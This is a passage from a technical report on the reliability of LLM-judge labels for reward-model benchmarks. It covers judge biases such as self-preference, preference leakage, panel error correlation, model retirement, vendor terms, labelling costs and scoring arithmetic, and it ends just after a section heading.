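Human labels are biased too. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also rated longer summaries more highly, and the JudgeBench researchers warned that non-experts may accept wrong answers that sound plausible. If people and GPT-4 shared all their biases, replacing one with the other would change little. Hou and colleagues tested how much their biases overlap when they judge answers that cite scientific papers.

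The study used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers had chosen between two answers to a scientific question. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, which was trained as a judge, compared the same pairs of answers in both orders. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, with the other features held constant. The table gives the change in percentage points when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

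| Feature | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, no clear effect for the other two |
| Longer answer | −1.2, not significant | Strong preference for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Much stronger for all four |

Both the researchers and the LLM judges favored answers with varied sources, but variety affected the judges' preferences three to four times as much. The researchers could open the cited papers, while the judges had only the text of the answers, so variety may have swayed the judges whether or not the papers supported the claims. A large number of citations also made the researchers less likely to favor an answer, but had this effect on only some of the judges.

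On a smaller set of 169 comparisons, human experts again preferred varied sources and fewer citations. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

None of the four judges was a GPT-4 model, and they differed so much that their results are weak evidence of what GPT-4 would do. But the results show that the choice of judge can determine whether a reward model learns to add citations or leave them out.

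### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own answers because they are its own or because they are better, so a high win rate for those answers is weak evidence of bias. The same ambiguity applies to GPT-4's ratings of its own answers in UltraFeedback.

Researchers have suggested two mechanisms for a real bias towards a model's own text. The model may recognise its own writing and favour it, or it may favour any text that it can easily predict, which usually includes its own.

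Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Each model then compared its answers with others whose scores were within a quarter of a point. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders and subtracted a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers.

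LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer less often than its baseline, at 19% against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no clear effect.

The baseline doesn't remove the effect of the judge's taste. It includes every pair of other models' answers with each answer in turn as the target, so it equals about half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's taste. If a judge likes lists and its own answers contain more lists than most, the method counts that as self-preference, although the judge would like the same answers just as much if another model had written them. The matching also relies on two LLMs to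 decide which answers are equally good. In a human check on deliberately difficult cases, people's groupings agreed with the matching on about 80% of pairs.

Awuni and colleagues avoid the problem of taste by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four open model families, each with a larger and a smaller model, and no model judged its own answers. They tested whether each family's judge favored that family's answers more than the other three judges did.

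| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias toward their own families. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak.

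The judges' preference for text from their own model family also remained after controlling for human verdicts on 248 pairs. Each word of their own family's text was about twice as predictable to the judges as other text, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the preference by 61%. This is consistent with predictability causing the preference but doesn't prove it.

### Blind judging and labels of authorship

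Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and had models judge material that contained none of their own prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

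Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than others'. GPT-5.5, for example, gave its own an average of 5.78 and others' 4.92. But strong selectors got high ratings from nearly every judge, so Chae and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. With these controls alone, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was unchanged, at about 0.18 points. It vanished only when they also dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them also found no significant self-preference on average. The effect differed considerably between judges, so some may still have favoured or disfavoured their own selections.

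In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues found that a label alone could produce the bias. They matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of who had made them. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 only lowered them. The effect also appeared with written research proposals, where the label added about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

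These results don't contradict Awuni and colleagues' findings. If judges favour familiar wording, the preference should disappear when that wording is removed. Ordinary preference data consists of prose, so the family effect of 3 to 8 points is probably the better guide to it, although neither study tested a GPT-4 model. *AgentLens* (2026), the one direct comparison with a recent GPT model, found a modest effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same set of coding work, which the two models had produced. Changing the judge moved the average score by about 4% of its range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work.

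Developers can easily avoid the labelling effect by hiding the authors' names and removing any sentence in which a model identifies itself. Familiar phrasing would still remain, and the safest way to deal with it is to use a judge unrelated to any of the models that wrote the answers. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five qualities and took the majority, which cut self-preference by 31.5% on average.

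### Preference leakage and circular benchmarks

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one, which may belong to another company, and the small model picks up some of the large model's phrasing and habits. Preference leakage, a term from 2025, is a judge's bias towards models trained on data generated by the judge or by a related model. For example, suppose one developer trains a model on GPT-4o's answers and another trains an equally good one on Gemini's. If GPT-4o compares the two, the first may win because its answers resemble GPT-4o's.

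Awuni and colleagues' results make leakage plausible but don't measure it, because the models in each of their families share a developer, not a teacher. If a judge favors predictable wording, a model trained to imitate the judge should benefit too. Leakage is also harder to spot than self-preference, because model names don't reveal it and developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

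This problem affects reward models more directly, because they are trained on the judge's labels. Suppose GPT-4 labels both the training data and the benchmark, and sometimes prefers a well-organised wrong answer to a plain correct one. A reward model trained on those labels learns the same preference. On each benchmark pair where GPT-4 made this mistake, that model is marked right for repeating it, while a better model is marked wrong for choosing the correct answer. The benchmark then partly measures similarity to GPT-4, and a higher score may mean that a model copies GPT-4's mistakes more closely.

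An LLM judge from the same model family as the labeller has a similar advantage. To avoid this, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges on the original RewardBench rather than RewardBench 2, where GPT-4o and Claude had supplied labels for the factuality questions.

### How DeepResearch RewardBench answers the charge

*DeepResearch RewardBench* tests whether reward models can judge long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. It has 331 items, each with two to four reports of similar length on the same question. The labels come mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored the reports with detailed rubrics from two earlier benchmarks. Three annotators with doctoral training then ranked the reports in each item. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped items on which the annotators couldn't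 agree.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and give three replies. First, neither of the two main labellers is among the 19 models they tested, and the only tested model involved in the labelling was GPT-4.1, which helped with early scoring of some items. Second, people verified all the labels. Third, scalar reward models, which have no connection with the labellers, rank in a consistent order across the parts of the benchmark.

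The human check is the strongest of these replies because it adds judgement from outside the models. But the annotators used the same rubrics as the LLMs, and the paper describes the check as removing items where people and the LLMs disagreed completely, so smaller errors may remain. The consistent order of the scalar models is weak evidence against circularity, since labels with a systematic bias could also produce it.

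Excluding the labellers still leaves in models related to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as one labeller, has the highest average score, at 78.9. On items with two reports, the leaders are GPT-4.1, with 91.9%, and Kimi K2, with 87.5%. A related Kimi model supplied extra scores during item selection. These three top models therefore all have some link with the labelling.

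There is little evidence of an unfair advantage. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which played no part in the labelling, average 77.8, only about a point behind Gemini. GPT-4.1's lead also disappears on items with three reports, where it finds the best one only 60% of the time. The best scalar model averages 63.8, well below the leading LLM judges, but LLM judges also produced the labels, so the gap may partly reflect shared standards. Labels made by people who had not seen the LLMs' rubrics or scores would show how much of the gap comes from those standards.

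### Panels of several judges

If one judge has odd tastes, a vote among several might cancel them out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and each had labels from 100 people. He recorded where each judge was wrong, calculated the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of any two judges, and converted it into a number of independent votes:

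$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of $\bar{\phi} = 0.39$, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges would barely help, because the formula's value never exceeds $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6 votes.

On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the judges' errors were even more alike, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of the pairs, whereas the best single judge was right on 95.5%. The majority of a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made no difference.

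This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct labels. Earlier research found that panels beat the average judge, so a panel can still protect a developer from relying on a bad judge. But judges can be wrong even when they all agree. On one of the sentence datasets, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59, higher than the 0.44 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. By the formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.3 independent votes. Kohli's figure comes from a different task and a later Claude than the one that checked RewardBench 2's factuality labels, but it suggests that Claude's agreement was a weaker check than agreement from an independent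 judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Panels can reduce biases specific to one model family, but the balance of families matters. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that weighted every family equally. Many errors, however, are common to all families. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, more than 60% of the LLM judges' mistakes came from using criteria outside the rubric, and the three judges Liu and colleagues analysed made such mistakes at about the same rate. Giving judges the rubric would address this cause directly, unlike adding a fourth judge.

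## Relying on a company's model as the labeller

GPT-4 is a commercial product, so OpenAI decides how long each version stays available, what customers may do with the output, and how much of the model they can inspect. These decisions affect a dataset even if every GPT-4 label in it is correct.

### Which GPT-4 versions still run

OpenAI sells dated versions of its models, called snapshots, so that developers can keep using one after a newer version appears, but each snapshot eventually stops accepting requests. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page of retirement notices and its current list of upcoming shutdowns.

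| Version | Example of use | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Ratings for Prometheus's test sets | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | FLASK ratings in *Prometheus 2* | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Labels for RMB | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Judge tested in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Early scoring for *DeepResearch RewardBench* | 14 January 2027 |

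The first GPT-4 snapshot, from March 2023, also shut down on 26 March 2026. In early December 2026, the general-purpose GPT-4 models still on sale are two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both. All of them are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI's list doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

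A few customers may keep access for longer, but university groups probably won't. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, lists GPT-4.1 as available until October 2027 for US government customers. OpenAI also offers some developers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model.

Published labels remain usable after a company shuts down the model that produced them, but nobody can extend the dataset with the same labeller. Adding answers from a 2026 model to RMB would require a different judge, and a gap between an old rating and a new one might then reflect the judges rather than the answers. Researchers also can't resubmit a doubtful pair in the opposite order, or relabel a sample to see how stable the labels were.

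Many datasets name the labeller only as "GPT-4", which doesn't identify the exact version. Even a fuller name can be an alias, which OpenAI can switch from one snapshot to another. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer complained that OpenAI's shutdown email mixed aliases with dated versions. Other companies' software can also show the wrong model name. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the company's automation tool may still display a retired GPT-4 name while sending requests to GPT-4.1.

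### How labels change with the version

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of MiniMax M2 and four sizes of Qwen3 to test whether newer or larger judges are more accurate on the same answers. On three sets of answer pairs, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but larger sizes brought no further reliable gains. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases.

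A model's labels can change between versions even if its accuracy stays the same. Two versions that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on up to 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The significance test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of pairs that only the old version got right with the number that only the new one did. If these numbers are equal, the test shows no difference, however many labels have changed.

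Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how individual scores changed between old and new versions of three open models. They had each version rate proposals taken from machine-learning conference submissions, then compared the average scores and counted how many proposals in the top 30% were different.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% |
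|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover would have happened anyway, because a judge's scores vary when it repeats the task. Beyond the turnover from repetition alone, the new version added only 12 points for Qwen but 35 for Gemma.

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a failure that its average does not show. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal. On a set of code reviews, it could still tell good work from bad, so a test on one kind of text may miss a failure on another.

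Zhang and Yang also compared two commercial snapshots, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer one was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations on the full set of proposals, and the two placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Zhang and Yang treat the comparison as descriptive because outsiders can't confirm that a dated model name always refers to the same weights.

For preference data, a uniformly stricter judge does little harm if it rates both answers in a pair, because both lose the same amount. A change in how the judge ranks the answers reverses labels, and a breakdown like Mistral's produces ties. Rescaling the new scores to match the old ones doesn't solve either problem. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores moved.

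### What OpenAI's terms say

Under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, business and API customers own the output but may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services. One exception covers models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the developer doesn't distribute or sell them to others. Another covers fine-tuning through OpenAI's services.

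The restriction dates back to at least August 2023, when OpenAI's business terms contained the same ban and the same exceptions (OpenAI, 2023). A version for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, keeps the wording of the ban. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the general business agreement now in force is dated 1 January 2026. The consumer terms, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), also forbid using output to develop competing models. They forbid extracting output automatically too, which rules out labelling a dataset with a script that runs through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

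It is unclear how the ban applies to reward models. A reward model sorts answers by quality, so a developer could argue that it falls under the exception for classifiers, but the exception wouldn't cover a model that the developer publishes. Developers also usually use reward models to train chat models, which may compete with OpenAI's. Training a chat model directly on GPT-4's preferences, as with DPO, comes closer to what the ban describes. A benchmark only measures models, but developers use the results to decide what to build next. The agreement doesn't define "develop" or "compete".

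These contract terms don't establish that training on GPT-4's labels infringes copyright, or that a court would enforce the ban against a particular dataset. The agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration, which makes public rulings less likely, though either side can ask a court to stop unauthorised use. OpenAI doesn't need to go to court to suspend a customer who breaks the agreement.

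Someone who downloads a published dataset may have no agreement with OpenAI, so whether the ban applies to them is a separate question. The dataset's licence doesn't settle this, because it passes on whatever rights the makers hold but can't release the makers from promises they made to OpenAI.

Starling, which was trained on Nectar's GPT-4 rankings, has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence with the added condition that nobody uses the model to compete with OpenAI. Nvidia paid people to rate HelpSteer2, and the paper mentions the limits that model providers place on commercial use of data from their models. Other dataset makers label with open models, which also have licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on the model's output, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which has no such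 condition.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's weights or training data, so a benchmark builder can't search the data for a question, its solution or one of the answers. If the data included any of these, GPT-4 might label that item correctly from memory but do worse on new ones, so a check on familiar items would overstate its accuracy.

Asking a model whether it recognises a text is an unreliable way to find out whether the text was in its training data. Zhang and Yang asked their open judges whether they recognised each proposal, then had them supply its title as a check. Gemma 3 claimed to recognise a proposal but couldn't identify it 36% of the time. The newer Qwen correctly identified 29% of the proposals and the older one 12%. Even a correct title doesn't prove that a proposal was in the training data, since a model may work out the title from the content.

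Bias is also harder to explain without access to the model's internal workings. Awuni and colleagues needed open models to test whether judges prefer predictable text, because the test uses the probability a model assigns to each word of a given answer. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes that need the model's internal activations, which commercial services don't provide. Some services return probabilities for the words the model writes, but a vendor can withdraw the feature.

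A builder can still measure many biases from the outside. Tests that swap the answers, pad one of them or hide the author's name need only the judge's verdict. Asking the same question many times, as Maia Polo and colleagues did, gives an estimate of probabilities that a vendor doesn't reveal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has judges give a graded verdict and sets the cut-off itself, so it can compare judges whatever their vendors reveal. When it edited the answers, judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after edits that shouldn't affect it, but only 0.319 for responding to edits that should. A consistent commercial judge may therefore be missing real differences, which a builder can also check from the outside.

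Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen and read its probabilities, but Meta and Alibaba haven't published the full training data either. Ai2 publishes the data for its Olmo models, so anyone can search it directly for contamination.

### What labels cost

OpenAI's *Deprecations* once listed prices alongside the shutdown dates. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 cost 30 dollars per million input tokens and 60 dollars per million output tokens. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o launched at 2.50 dollars for input and 10 dollars for output. The table estimates the cost of labelling 10,000 pairs, assuming that each comparison takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens and the model judges every pair in both orders. The figure for human labelling comes from the crowdworker costs that Dubois and colleagues reported.

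| Labeller | Date of price | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one label per pair | 2023 | About $3,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 version | $840 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $90 |

Dubois and colleagues' model labels cost less than the GPT-4 figure, partly because some of them came from cheaper models. Specialists such as lawyers cost far more than crowdworkers.

An open model has no fixed price per label, because the cost depends on the hardware and how fully the developer uses it. To take invented figures, if a rented server cost 20 dollars an hour and could label 5,000 pairs an hour, 10,000 pairs would cost 40 dollars, plus the staff time needed to set up the server. A commercial service may well be cheaper overall for a few thousand labels, but an open model can save money on larger jobs, which is why Jin and colleagues used only open models for their second set of prompts.

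Model labels are now so cheap that checking them can cost more than producing them. Having three crowdworkers label a sample of 500 pairs at the 2023 rate costs 450 dollars, five times the GPT-4o cost in the table.

### The case for commercial judges

A small team can start labelling with a commercial model the same day, without buying or renting hardware. Its labels often agree with one person's judgement about as well as another person's would. A cheaper or more open judge may be more biased. In Soumik's tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B was more biased towards padding and markdown than GPT-4o.

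Model retirement is also a weaker objection when the alternative is human labelling. A human-labelled dataset is just as hard to extend consistently, because nobody can reassemble the crowdworkers of 2023 and have them judge new answers with the same habits and moods. Its makers also rarely record as much about each label as a program can. Open models do have a clear advantage here, because a developer can keep running the old version even if a newer one behaves differently, as Mistral's did.

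A reasonable compromise is to label most of the data with a commercial model, have people check a sample of the labels, and also label part of the data with an open model. Later researchers could then reproduce the open model's labels even after the commercial version is no longer available.

### What a dataset should record

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each pair before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and it didn't save the original text or the number of failures. Without those records, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from debate and how much from correcting the false "A" verdicts.

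The following records would let others trace a label back to its source:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model name returned with each response, or a hash identifying an open model's weights | Shows which version produced the label, even if the request used an alias |
| Date of each request | Helps to detect unannounced changes |
| Full prompt, with any rubric and the order of the answers | Allows others to repeat the request and test for position bias |
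| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning level | Separates a change of version from a change of settings |
| Raw output, including failed requests | Allows others to extract the labels again |
| Rules for reading verdicts, handling ties and combining ratings | Shows how the output became a chosen and a rejected answer |
| Terms and licences in force at the time | Helps later users to judge what they may do with the data |

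Zhang and Yang released all their 14,882 judge calls with model names and raw outputs, so this level of detail is practical. Others may need such records later. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs from a retired version of GPT-3.5, and nobody had replied a month later.

A builder who expects to extend a dataset should also keep a small set of items for comparing the old judge with its replacement. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls. It tests first whether the new judge gives most items the same score, then whether the order of the items has changed more than it does between repeated runs of one version, and finally whether the scores have simply shifted. The check gives only a rough guide to the size of a change. On Zhang and Yang's own test items, the measured shift was too large for Gemma (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.11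 on the main pool) and too small for the GPT models (0.45 against 0.73). A builder also has to collect scores from the old version, including repeated ones, before it is shut down. For datasets labelled with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, the deadline on OpenAI's own service is 14 January 2027.

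## Scoring reward models and finding wrong labels

A reward model's score on a benchmark depends partly on how the builders count ties and combine categories. On small test sets, chance adds an error of several points. Wrong labels can also put a worse model ahead of a better one.

### Scoring a small set by hand

In this invented set, an LLM judge has rated both answers in eight pairs from 1 to 10:

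| Pair | Category | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | 9 | 6 | Right |
| 2 | Chat | 8 | 5 | Right |
| 3 | Chat | 8 | 7 | Right |
| 4 | Chat | 7 | 4 | Right |
| 5 | Chat | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 6 | Chat | 6 | 8 | Wrong |
| 7 | Maths | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 8 | Maths | 5 | 9 | Wrong |

The judge's pairwise accuracy ranges from 50% to 75%, depending on the rule for ties. The last column below shows the results of the same rules for a second judge, which is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on 50%.

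| Rule for ties | Eight pairs | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 4 of 8, or 50% | 40% |
| Give half credit, or break them at random | 5 of 8, or 62.5% | 65% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 6, or 67% | 80% |
| Count them as right | 6 of 8, or 75% | 90% |

Girrbach and colleagues use the second judge to show how random tie-breaking can inflate a judge's accuracy. A coin flip is right on half of the ties on average, which raises this judge's accuracy from 40% to 65%. The 65% is still a fair figure for a developer who has to pick one answer and would flip a coin whenever the judge tied. However, a scalar reward model that never ties and is wrong on 35% of pairs also scores 65%, even though it makes more than three times as many outright mistakes as the judge. Publishing the share of ties next to the accuracy would reveal this difference.

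The overall score also depends on how categories are weighted. With half credit for ties, the judge in the first table scores 75% on chat and 25% on maths. Its accuracy over all eight pairs is 62.5%, but the average of the two categories is 50%, because the two maths pairs then count as much as the six chat pairs. RewardBench 2 averages its six domains this way, so an item in Precise Instruction Following (160 items) counts about three times as much as one in Focus (495 items).

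A reward model's overall score can hide poor results in one category. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five well-regarded reward models on ETHICS, a set of moral judgements in five categories. All five scored between 70% and 75% overall, but they scored at least 93% on questions about virtues and only 42% to 56% on utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two situations.

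The prompt partly caused the low category score. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard utilitarian questions rose to between 69% and 79%. A clearer instruction had a larger effect on a set of everyday moral questions, raising INF-ORM-70B's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. A low category score is therefore a reason to check the items before concluding that a model lacks the skill.

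### One correct answer in four

RewardBench 2 gives a reward model credit for an item only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. A model that gives the correct answer 2.1 and the wrong ones 1.4, 0.3 and 2.6 gets no credit, even though it orders two of the three pairs correctly. If a model scored the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 73% of items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is one reason scores are lower on RewardBench 2 than on pairwise benchmarks.

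Malik and colleagues tested LLM judges in two ways, by showing them all four answers and asking for the best, and by having them rate each answer separately. They reported the better result for each judge. This gives judges a slight advantage over trained reward models, which were tested in only one way. In the rating version, a judge that gives the correct answer the joint highest rating gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. This is the average score from picking at random among the tied answers, so a judge can't gain by rating everything the same.

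### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain needs a different score because its questions have several correct answers. Malik and colleagues combine two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Here are invented scores from two reward models for answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

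| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Green (correct) | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both models pass the first test, and ordinary accuracy would not distinguish them. Model A also passes the second, because its scores for the correct answers are within 0.8 points of each other and all at least 1.2 points above its score for "brown". Model B fails the second test because it scores "red" 5.5 points above "violet" but "violet" only half a point above "brown". A policy trained on Model B's scores would learn to answer "red" every time, and would gain much more from switching from "violet" to "red" than from "brown" to "violet".

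### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, so another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points either way on the 160 items of Precise Instruction Following. It is about 5 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, 13 points on its 56 maths pairs, and less than 1 point on the 16,038 human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

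Averaging several domains reduces the error. The leading model in Malik and colleagues' table has a margin of error of about 2 points on its six-domain average, if the Ties score behaves like an ordinary percentage. Its lead over the next model is also about 2 points.

Two models that answer the same items are easier to compare than these margins suggest, because items on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 160 items, and the first is right on 13 of those and the second on 7. The first model leads by 3.75 points, with a margin of about 5.5, so the lead could still be due to chance. If they disagreed on 60 items and the lead were the same, the margin would be over 9 points. Developers need item-level results to do this calculation, and leaderboards often leave them out.

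The formula gives too small a margin of error for benchmarks that reuse their prompts. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each prompt, and a model that misinterprets the prompt may get all nine wrong. The margin should be based on the number of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

### Scores of judges and trained reward models

The RewardBench 2 results from 2025 are a useful earlier reference point because they show where each kind of scorer did well. In this table, the Skywork model is a trained scalar model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two are LLM judges.

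| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | LMUnit 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model on mathematics and 18 points lower on staying on topic. Both gaps are well beyond sampling error, but the 4-point gap on precise instructions is not.

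Small trained models could also match large commercial judges at that time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the developers' own tests on seven benchmarks, in which GPT-4o averaged 70.4 as a judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.8. Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9, and an 8-billion-parameter version averaged 79.3.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared six trained reward models with 108 general language models. Relative to their own averages, the reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual multiple-choice questions in mathematics. The differences were consistent but modest.

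*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 30 September 2026) introduced a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Across five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, it matched or beat other reward models with the same training data and underlying language model. Wang and colleagues describe it as approaching GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge at far lower cost. On the long research reports of *DeepResearch RewardBench*, however, LLM judges did far better than reward models that output a single score.

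Trained reward models therefore still offer good accuracy for their cost on short chat answers, while judges do better on tasks that need calculation or a long chain of checks. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, so these comparisons are a poor guide to how well the strongest judges of late 2026 would do.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share $e$ of a benchmark's pairs have the wrong label, and a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ on every pair. On correctly labelled pairs it gets credit for being right. On wrongly labelled pairs it gets credit only for being wrong. Its expected score is

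$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. A model whose true accuracy is 85% scores 78%, so the wrong labels shrink a real gap of 10 points to 8 and make it harder to distinguish from chance.

If all models behaved like this, wrong labels would lower the scores but leave the order of the models intact. But a model may have learned the same mistakes that the labels contain. Take a second reward model that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled pairs and agrees with every wrong label:

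| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from the 90% of labels that are correct | 85.5 points | 81 points |
| Credit from the 10% that are wrong | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Benchmark score | 86% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 81% |

The second model scores 5 points higher although it is 14 points less accurate. This extreme case shows why GPT-4's labels are risky in a benchmark when the reward models were also trained on GPT-4's labels. Even uncommon wrong labels can reverse a ranking, because strong models are often only a few points apart.

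On an item with four answers, a random mistake is less likely to match a wrong label, because the model has to pick the same wrong answer out of three. If the first model spreads its errors evenly, it scores 85.7% instead of 86%. A model that copies the wrong labels still gets full credit on those items.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of true accuracy, $a = (s-e)/(1-2e)$. This works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors. It also requires knowing $e$, which usually means checking the labels.

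### Finding wrong labels from response patterns

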